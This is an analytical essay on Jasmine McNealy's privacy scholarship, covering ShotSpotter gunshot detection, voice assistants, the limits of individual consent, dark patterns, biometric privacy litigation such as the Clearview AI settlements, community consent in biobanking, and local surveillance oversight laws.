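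Critics say police place the sensors by race. According to *The Burden on Communities of Color*, a campaign page by End Police Surveillance, the 12 Chicago police districts with ShotSpotter were the 12 with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. In *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a 2025 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, VerBruggen replied that shootings explain the pattern. He compared maps of Chicago, New York and Miami and found that the sensors' locations closely matched those of gun violence, although he called the method illustrative rather than definitive.

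The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) mostly supports him. Auditors found that sensors generally went where shootings were most common, but that the first installations left out five precincts with high shooting rates. The reason for the placement matters little to McNealy's argument, because a neighbourhood chosen for its shootings may still have had no say in whether it got microphones.

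Most ShotSpotter alerts lead to no evidence of a crime. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts over 17 months and found that 4,556, or 9.1%, produced evidence of a gun-related offence. Excluding the roughly 8,000 alerts with no recorded outcome, the figure is 10.9%. SoundThinking objected in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit examined how police used the tool, not whether it worked, and that the data were incomplete. In New York, the Comptroller found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months sampled. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

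An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. VerBruggen points out that revolvers don't eject their casings, and that someone may pick up casings from other guns. He cites figures from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where 43% of alerts produced distinct evidence of gunfire and only 1% were confirmed false positives. But these figures measure the machine's accuracy more than its effect on residents. Officers arrive expecting a gunman whether or not anyone has fired, so every alert puts people nearby at some risk.

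The best evidence for McNealy's community argument comes from written reports of police stops. The Chicago Office of Inspector General searched them for mentions of ShotSpotter and found another 1,366 stops that it could not match to a specific alert. Many of the reports it sampled referred to the general volume of alerts in the area. The office concluded that the system had changed how some officers saw and treated people where alerts were frequent. Sound data therefore affected people because of where they were, though they may have made no noise themselves. The finding covers one city and doesn't show how many officers behaved this way.

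Conversations seem to be a smaller problem. In a 2019 review requested by the company, New York University's Policing Project found "relatively limited privacy risks", though it thought that sensors could capture voices nearby. The company agreed to keep less audio and not to share the sensors' locations. Keeping the locations secret protects against misuse by the police, but it also prevents residents from finding out where the microphones are, which conflicts with McNealy's wish to expose powerful organisations' practices.

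Gunshot detectors also have benefits. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in New York's June 2023 sample, and police reached alerts about a minute and a half faster than callers who reported outdoor gunfire. Olson, Adams and Fulmer (2025), in *Shootings, seizures, and speed*, found a marked rise in detected shootings after Columbia, South Carolina, installed detectors. Whether the technology prevents crime is much less clear. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, quotes one 2026 review that found no consistent reduction in crime and another that found no evidence of improved public safety.

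Phoenix nevertheless voted 8–1 on December 2, 2026, to keep using FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter. Detroit had renewed its ShotSpotter contract in June by only 5–4 (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, but in November 2026 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). Votes like these are collective decisions of a sort, but most of the people a council represents may live outside the monitored area.

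### Did the owner agree to it?

McNealy anticipates the objection that anyone who puts a voice assistant in their home accepts the risk, especially when a privacy policy describes the recording. She replies that devices have listened to more than their owners agreed to. In 2019, *The Guardian* reported that Apple contractors regularly heard confidential details in recordings from the assistant Siri. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended recordings, in a deal made public in January 2025. Terms can also change after purchase. In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings off the company's servers. Visitors and children in the house never accepted the terms.

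McNealy notes that many journalists and scholars have rejected the popular belief that phones secretly listen to choose advertisements. She says only that the unease behind the belief is legitimate.

Voice control also helps people who have trouble seeing a screen or using their hands. McNealy acknowledges this benefit without addressing it separately, but the policy she favours allows for it. She wants lawmakers to specify which kinds of data collection are permissible, and to make clear that collecting data for one purpose doesn't permit using them for another. A smart speaker could then process a spoken request to turn on the lights, but its maker could not use the recording to look for signs of depression. This is more promising than asking disabled users to choose between privacy and a working device.

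### Recordings that the public needs

A right not to be recorded could also protect people who deserve scrutiny. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court blocked Illinois from using its eavesdropping law against people who openly audio-recorded police officers at work in public, because it thought this use probably violated the First Amendment. McNealy accepts that some public uses of data are valuable and says the law should leave room for research and evidence-based government. She doesn't say how it should treat a bystander recording on a phone. Her focus on organisations suggests an exemption for individuals, but that wouldn't cover news companies, the defendants in most of the cases she discusses.

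The First Amendment may protect commercial uses of data too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Drug companies wanted the records to tailor their sales pitches. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others, such as researchers, use the same information, and said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. By that reasoning, a law that barred only advertisers from using voice data could violate the First Amendment.

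McNealy's essay doesn't discuss *Sorrell*, but her proposal is partly protected against a challenge based on it. The pharmacies in that case already held the records for other reasons, whereas McNealy mainly targets collection itself, and *Shulman* suggests that courts are more willing to limit recording than publication. The Court in *Sorrell* also indicated that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances. A general rule with a short list of permitted purposes would therefore probably be safer than a ban on one disfavoured use. It would still face a challenge wherever it restricted what people may do with lawfully obtained information, and a list that favoured some speakers over others would have the same flaw as Vermont's law.

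### The law on voice analysis in 2026

As of 2026, transcribing speech and recognising speakers are routine, and AI note-takers are used in many ordinary meetings. Inferring emotions or illness from someone's tone is still much more contested. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools from biometric data, including their voices, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

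American protection is patchier. Ritter warned in 2021 that federal privacy laws, which apply only to particular sectors, didn't fully cover information inferred from voices. That gap remains because there is still no general privacy law. Ritter would fill it by requiring consent for specific purposes and having independent boards review how companies use data. McNealy also cares about the purposes data is used for, but doesn't trust consent to enforce them. Some newer rules cover voiceprints, which identify a speaker. The Federal Trade Commission added them to its children's online privacy rule in 2025, and several states' biometric laws include them. These rules may not apply when a company guesses someone's mood from their voice without trying to identify them.

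Courts have meanwhile applied older eavesdropping laws to the new software. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called several companies' customer service lines alleged that Google had used AI to listen to their calls, transcribe them and suggest replies to staff. A federal judge let the case proceed under California law, reasoning that Google could count as an outsider to the calls because it was capable of using the data for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Under the federal one-party rule, the company that answered the phone could usually have consented to the software alone.

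## If individual consent fails, what does McNealy want in its place?

Callers to those customer service lines could at least say they had never agreed to the software. McNealy's 2024 chapter *Consent (Still) Won't Save Us*, in the book *Feminist Cyberlaw*, addresses the harder case of people who did agree to something. It argues that their agreement should count for much less than it does under American law, and that the law should forbid some data collection even when people have agreed to it. McNealy's other work adds two remedies: communities can have a say over data about their members, and they can teach one another to avoid surveillance.

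### Where an agreement ends

The chapter opens with Emily Sears, an Australian model with more than two million Instagram followers. Men kept sending her unsolicited photographs of their genitals. In 2016 news sites reported that Sears had started telling the senders' girlfriends, whom she found through the men's accounts, and that the men quickly apologised. McNealy asks what each person had agreed to. The men had chosen to show themselves to Sears, though perhaps to nobody else. Sears had accepted messages from strangers by running a public account, but she hadn't agreed to receive those pictures, and the girlfriends hadn't agreed to any of it.

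McNealy concludes that consent depends on the relationship between people and on what the technology lets them control. Instagram gave Sears no way to refuse such pictures in advance. The story is a little odd as a privacy example, because it is mostly about unwanted messages and the harassers were the ones with a secret to keep.

Two lawsuits over health information are better examples of the law limiting what listeners can do with information that the plaintiffs shared voluntarily. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), a company nurse told a woman's co-workers about her mastectomy, and an Illinois appeals court let the woman sue. *Multimedia WMAZ v. Kubach* (1994) is the source of the Georgia rule that Strahilevitz discussed. A man had told about sixty people that he had HIV. He then appeared on television after the producers promised to hide his identity, but they hid it badly. The court held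 that he still had an expectation of privacy because the people he had told cared about him.

Notice and choice sets no such limit, since a single agreement covers whatever the company has disclosed. McNealy traces the idea to Alan Westin's 1967 definition of privacy as control over information, which many data protection laws adopted. Westin wrote of "the claim of individuals, groups, or institutions", but the laws mostly applied his definition to individuals.

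Better notices wouldn't solve the problem because of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox. Most users can't understand a notice that describes everything a company does with data, and a notice simple enough for them to understand leaves out details they need to make a decision. Nissenbaum would instead judge each use of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, an approach called contextual integrity.

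Outside research supports the claim that people can't manage all these notices. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would spend about 200 hours a year reading the privacy policy of every website they visited. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed terms that included handing over their first-born child as payment.

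### Designs that steer the choice

Some companies also make refusing harder than it needs to be. McNealy (2021), in *What Are Dark Patterns?*, describes design elements that trick or pressure people into choices they did not intend, such as mislabelled buttons, options that are hard to undo, and colours that draw attention away from one answer. McNealy and Stephanie Nguyen, who later became the FTC's chief technologist, give examples in *I, Obscura*, including Tinder's use of swiping habits to make money and Candy Crush's pressure on players to buy things.

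In April 2021 both women spoke on an FTC workshop panel about dark patterns and communities of color, which they then wrote up for Data & Society. In its *Dark patterns workshop agenda*, the FTC assumed that these communities' long-standing disadvantages in the marketplace had carried over to the internet. The evidence from the workshop was more limited. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC brings dark patterns to light*, the panelist Mutale Nkonde described a ProPublica investigation of a tax-preparation service that offered free help. ProPublica had reported that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, steered people who qualified for free filing towards paid products. Intuit agreed in 2022 to pay $141 million to settle with the states. That case shows harm to people on low incomes, many of whom are people of color, but it does not show a separate effect of race.

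Panelists also said that companies used zip codes to target communities of color and sold their private information, according to a summary on LexBlog. One question the FTC wanted answered was whether consumers of color were disproportionately affected. A public tip line for dark patterns couldn't provide the answer, because the people who sent in examples tended to be comfortable with technology already. The Rita Allen Foundation acknowledged this and called for direct work with underserved communities of color.

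There is firmer evidence that the designs work. In experiments that Jamie Luguri and Strahilevitz published in 2021, about 11% of people accepted a dubious data protection plan when the screen was neutral. Mild dark patterns raised that to 26% and aggressive ones to 42%. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild versions. These results undermine the idea that a click always expresses a choice, but a law can address dark patterns without giving up on consent. California, for example, no longer counts an agreement as consent if a company got it through dark patterns. The transparency paradox is a deeper problem because it would remain even if companies stopped using dark patterns.

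### A consent law that worked like a ban

McNealy's main legal example is face recognition. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how blameworthy the company was, without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its face recognition, and Google agreed to pay $100 million. McNealy thinks such cases offer only a little relief, because they still depend on whether each user agreed.

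Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without anyone's agreement, often against the sites' rules. It sold police and other customers a tool for finding a person from a picture of their face. Someone could have read every word of Facebook's terms without learning that Clearview existed. McNealy sees this as proof that accepting a website's terms can't protect people from outsiders.

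The case does prove that, but it also shows what a strict consent law can do. Clearview could not ask billions of strangers for a written release, so the duty to ask worked much like a ban. McNealy describes the settlement as the result of a class action, but there were two sets of cases with very different results. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued alongside organisations that work with survivors of sexual violence, sex workers and Latina immigrants. In their May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. A federal judge approved the class action settlement in March 2025, over the objections of more than twenty attorneys general. That settlement did not require Clearview to stop collecting faces. It gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth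 an estimated $52 million, so they now benefit if Clearview does well.

The community organisations won a limit on the company's conduct, and the individuals won a share in its business. This is good evidence for McNealy's view that groups should have a role in privacy law, although the groups succeeded by using a statute about individual consent. The statute also contains a rule closer to the one McNealy wants, which forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric data even if those people agree.

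### Limits that apply whatever people click

In her chapter, McNealy calls for a framework that prohibits certain collection and sharing "at the outset", even if this rules out some business models. The chapter doesn't list the practices to ban. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio had attempted such a list in a 2020 draft bill, the Data Accountability and Transparency Act, which he offered as a replacement for the consent model. The bill would have let companies collect, use or share personal data only for permitted purposes, such as providing something the person had asked for. It would also have banned facial recognition, outlawed discriminatory uses of data in areas such as housing and jobs, and created a new federal agency.

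Congress never passed it. A later bipartisan bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would also have limited collection to what companies needed for listed purposes. It cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never got a floor vote.

Most state privacy laws do less. They typically limit collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can often collect more by disclosing more. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, goes further by limiting collection to what is reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. It also applies a stricter test to sensitive data and bans its sale even when the consumer agrees. Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026.

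These laws meet McNealy's first demand better than her second, that the law recognise everyone connected to the data. Maryland's test depends only on what the consumer requested, so it would do little for someone filmed by a neighbour's doorbell. A law for bystanders would need a separate test, perhaps one that limits how long a company may keep their images.

Legislators may also find it hard to predict how a rule will affect an actual product. McNealy, Dennis Jen and Nguyen built prototypes to show the likely effects of three privacy bills, according to the University of Florida's *Jasmine McNealy Co-Authors Article on Policy Prototyping* (2022). This practical idea would suit bans as well as consent screens.

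### Asking a community first

McNealy's work on community consent comes from medicine, where researchers keep biobanks, which are large stores of tissue, DNA and health records. The nonprofit Sage Bionetworks has been building a toolkit, CHIRON, to help researchers and ethics boards consider the communities the data comes from. Megan Doerr leads the project, and Sage's *Introducing CHIRON* (2025) lists McNealy as a member of the project's academic workgroup.

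In *Community consent*, McNealy and Doerr (2024) start from the 23andMe breach and the GEDmatch case and argue that researchers working with networked health data must seek agreement from the community as well as from each participant. They list four benefits: news of the project spreads, resistance falls, individuals worry less about what their leaders think, and researchers can recruit people in ways that suit the community. At least three of these also help researchers find participants, so the list is a weaker argument for the community's interests than it first appears.

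The dispute between the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona State University provides a better argument. Starting in 1990, members of the tribe gave blood for what they believed was diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. These studies had implications for the reputation and origin story of every member, including those who had given no blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

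In their essay's subtitle, McNealy and Doerr describe community consent as "neither a ceiling nor a floor", meaning neither an ideal to aim for nor a minimum requirement. They prefer to call it infrastructure, a lasting way for communities to take part in decisions about data. Sage Bionetworks' *The CHIRON blog series* (2026) adds that it isn't "a trump card to override individuals". But a step that researchers "must" take sounds a lot like a minimum requirement, and they don't explain what should happen if researchers go ahead after a community refuses.

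In 2025 McNealy and Doerr published *Challenges to Demonstrated Consent in Biobanking* in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, responding to a proposal to repair individual consent with technology. The proposal, *Enabling demonstrated consent for biobanking with blockchain and generative AI*, would give each donated sample its own digital token recording every planned and past use, and a language model would help explain those uses to the donor. McNealy and Doerr's title identifies technical, ethical and regulatory difficulties. The argument of their 2024 essay implies one difficulty, that a perfect record of what happened to a sample would inform the donor but give the donor's relatives no say.

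The proposal does address a real weakness. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that most biobanks still rely on broad consent, in which donors agree to a general range of future research. Dynamic consent, which lets people revise their choices online, remains mostly in pilot projects, according to the review. It also describes a recent controversy over the use of UK Biobank data in research connected to insurance and embryo screening. Donors who had pictured medical treatments might not have expected these uses.

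### Who speaks, and who can refuse?

Some Indigenous nations have governments that can give or refuse consent for their members. People who share a diagnosis, or who identify with a group but live far apart, usually have nobody with that authority. McNealy and Doerr tell researchers to investigate who could best represent such a community and to publish that nobody can fully represent it. This is honest, but it lets researchers choose the representative when they have an interest in getting consent.

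Peggy Shephard of the community organisation West Harlem Environmental Action raised the same problem. Quoted in *Ethics in Environmental Health*, she doubted that real "community consent" for research ever exists, and asked whether one local group's approval was enough or several had to agree. South Africa's guidelines ask for community consent before adolescents join some studies without a parent's permission. *Parental waivers to enable adolescent participation in certain forms of health research* found that this added little protection, since the guidelines didn't say whom to consult. This was especially unclear for national and online studies, which suggests that community consent would be hard to use with apps.

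Members may also disagree with their leaders. McNealy and Doerr discuss All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health that faced criticism in 2018 for recruiting Native Americans in cities without consulting tribes. They side with the tribes against researchers who use individual freedom to bypass them. But they also ask about people who aren't formal members, reject the tribe's leadership or simply want to take part, and they leave that question open.

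Research ethics offers one answer. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* describes malaria trials in Mali that sought consent in steps, starting with the community, and argues that each social unit consulted must have a veto. A leader can then stop a study but can't consent on anyone else's behalf. People in a Yoruba community in Nigeria seem to have agreed that a leader's approval doesn't bind individuals. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, three of the four community elders, 80% of researchers and 60% of the members of some focus groups said that individuals were still free to decide for themselves, regardless of what the ruler had approved.

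The veto protects people who want to refuse more than it protects people who want to join. It also can't extend to everyone the data might affect. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out that drivers expose pedestrians to a tiny risk without asking them, and that a world would be unworkable if everyone affected by an action could veto it. McNealy would need to set some threshold of harm that a study must reach before a distant cousin's objection could stop it.

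For commercial data, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that could accept a use of data, accept it with conditions or reject it. They would publish only recommendations that at least 75% of the assembly supported. This threshold protects minorities from a narrow majority, but if 60% wanted to reject a company's plan, the assembly would recommend nothing, and the company could carry on unless the law required approval.

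### When the community is a city

Dissent is a harder problem with police surveillance, because a resident can decline to give blood but can't opt out of a camera on their street. The nearest thing to community consent is a vote by elected representatives. In 2016 the ACLU began campaigning for laws that require police to get public approval for surveillance technology, and more than twenty local governments have since adopted them. Police typically have to publish a proposed policy and a report on its likely effects before the council votes.

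San Diego shows both the need for these laws and their weakness. The city had installed thousands of streetlights with cameras, presenting them mainly as a way to save energy, and residents later learned that police were using the footage. The outcry led to an oversight law in 2022. The next year, the city's new Privacy Advisory Board recommended rejecting a police plan for streetlight cameras and license plate readers. The city council approved the plan anyway and narrowed the law in 2024.

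San Francisco has a similar record. In 2019 it became the first big American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, and the same law created its approval process. Three years later, supervisors used that process to let police watch private cameras live, with the owners' permission. In March 2024 voters allowed police to try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. Relying on communities means accepting that a majority may want more surveillance.

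Consultation can therefore give surveillance a legitimacy that it would otherwise lack. But police in most cities can buy the same equipment without a special vote, so consultation should be compared with that practice. Oversight laws produce public documents and give opponents a chance to win, as they did in Oakland, which banned predictive policing in 2021. Disclosure by itself achieves less. New York City's 2020 law requires police to publish their policies but gives the council no veto, and the police department's inspector general found in 2022 that many of the policies relied on generic language.

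These laws would better address McNealy's concerns if the people being watched had more than an advisory role. A council could, for instance, require support from representatives of the affected neighbourhood as well as a citywide majority. Residents who were outvoted would still be under surveillance, so some limits, such as Oakland's ban, shouldn't depend on a new vote each time.

### Rent parties and cryptoparties

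Communities can also act without waiting for a council. In the 1920s, tenants in Harlem held rent parties, where guests listened to jazz and paid an entry fee that helped the host cover the rent. In her talk *Cryptoparty as Rent Party*, McNealy (2019) compared them with cryptoparties, where people teach one another to use encryption and other tools against surveillance. According to Data & Society's description of the talk, communities use both to fill gaps in the infrastructure around them.

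Teaching a group makes sense for networked data. An encrypted messaging app is useful only if the other person has it too, and someone who learns how relatives' DNA tests expose them may talk to a cousin before the cousin uploads anything. But teaching does little about a microphone on a lamp post. Rent parties helped people keep their homes without lowering the rent, and cryptoparties have much the same limitation. Cryptoparties also mean extra work for people with the least time and money, which was one of McNealy's objections to privacy notices.

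### What individual consent is still good for

Medicine adopted strict consent rules partly because of abuses like the Nazi experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that the Nuremberg Code, a response to those experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". A community's approval can't replace the subject's own consent, and McNealy and Doerr agree that it shouldn't.

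Others think consent to data use can be improved. Hutton and Henderson (2017), in *Beyond the EULA*, accepted that people often can't read existing agreements, but argued that better methods could produce meaningful consent to data mining. More recently, *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* argued that later regulation can't substitute for telling patients, when researchers collect their data, that language models might one day infer illnesses from it. The article also notes that training a model is practically irreversible. That point also supports McNealy, since nobody can explain in advance what future models will be able to infer.

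Asking for consent can work when the question is simple. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and industry estimates suggest that most users refuse. The prompt is short, it appears at the relevant moment, and users lose nothing by refusing, but it protects only the person using the phone.

McNealy's objections apply mainly to consent as a company's defence, where one click excuses everything that follows. They are much weaker against consent as a person's power to refuse. Daniel Solove, the privacy scholar who would regulate harmful uses of data, has proposed keeping the two apart. In 2024 he argued that most privacy consent is "murky" and should give companies only a weak, limited permission, with duties to avoid unexpected uses and unreasonable risks. A law could combine that with McNealy's bans by forbidding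 the sale of face scans altogether, letting a person refuse to give one to an app, and still holding the app responsible for what it does with the scans of people who agreed.
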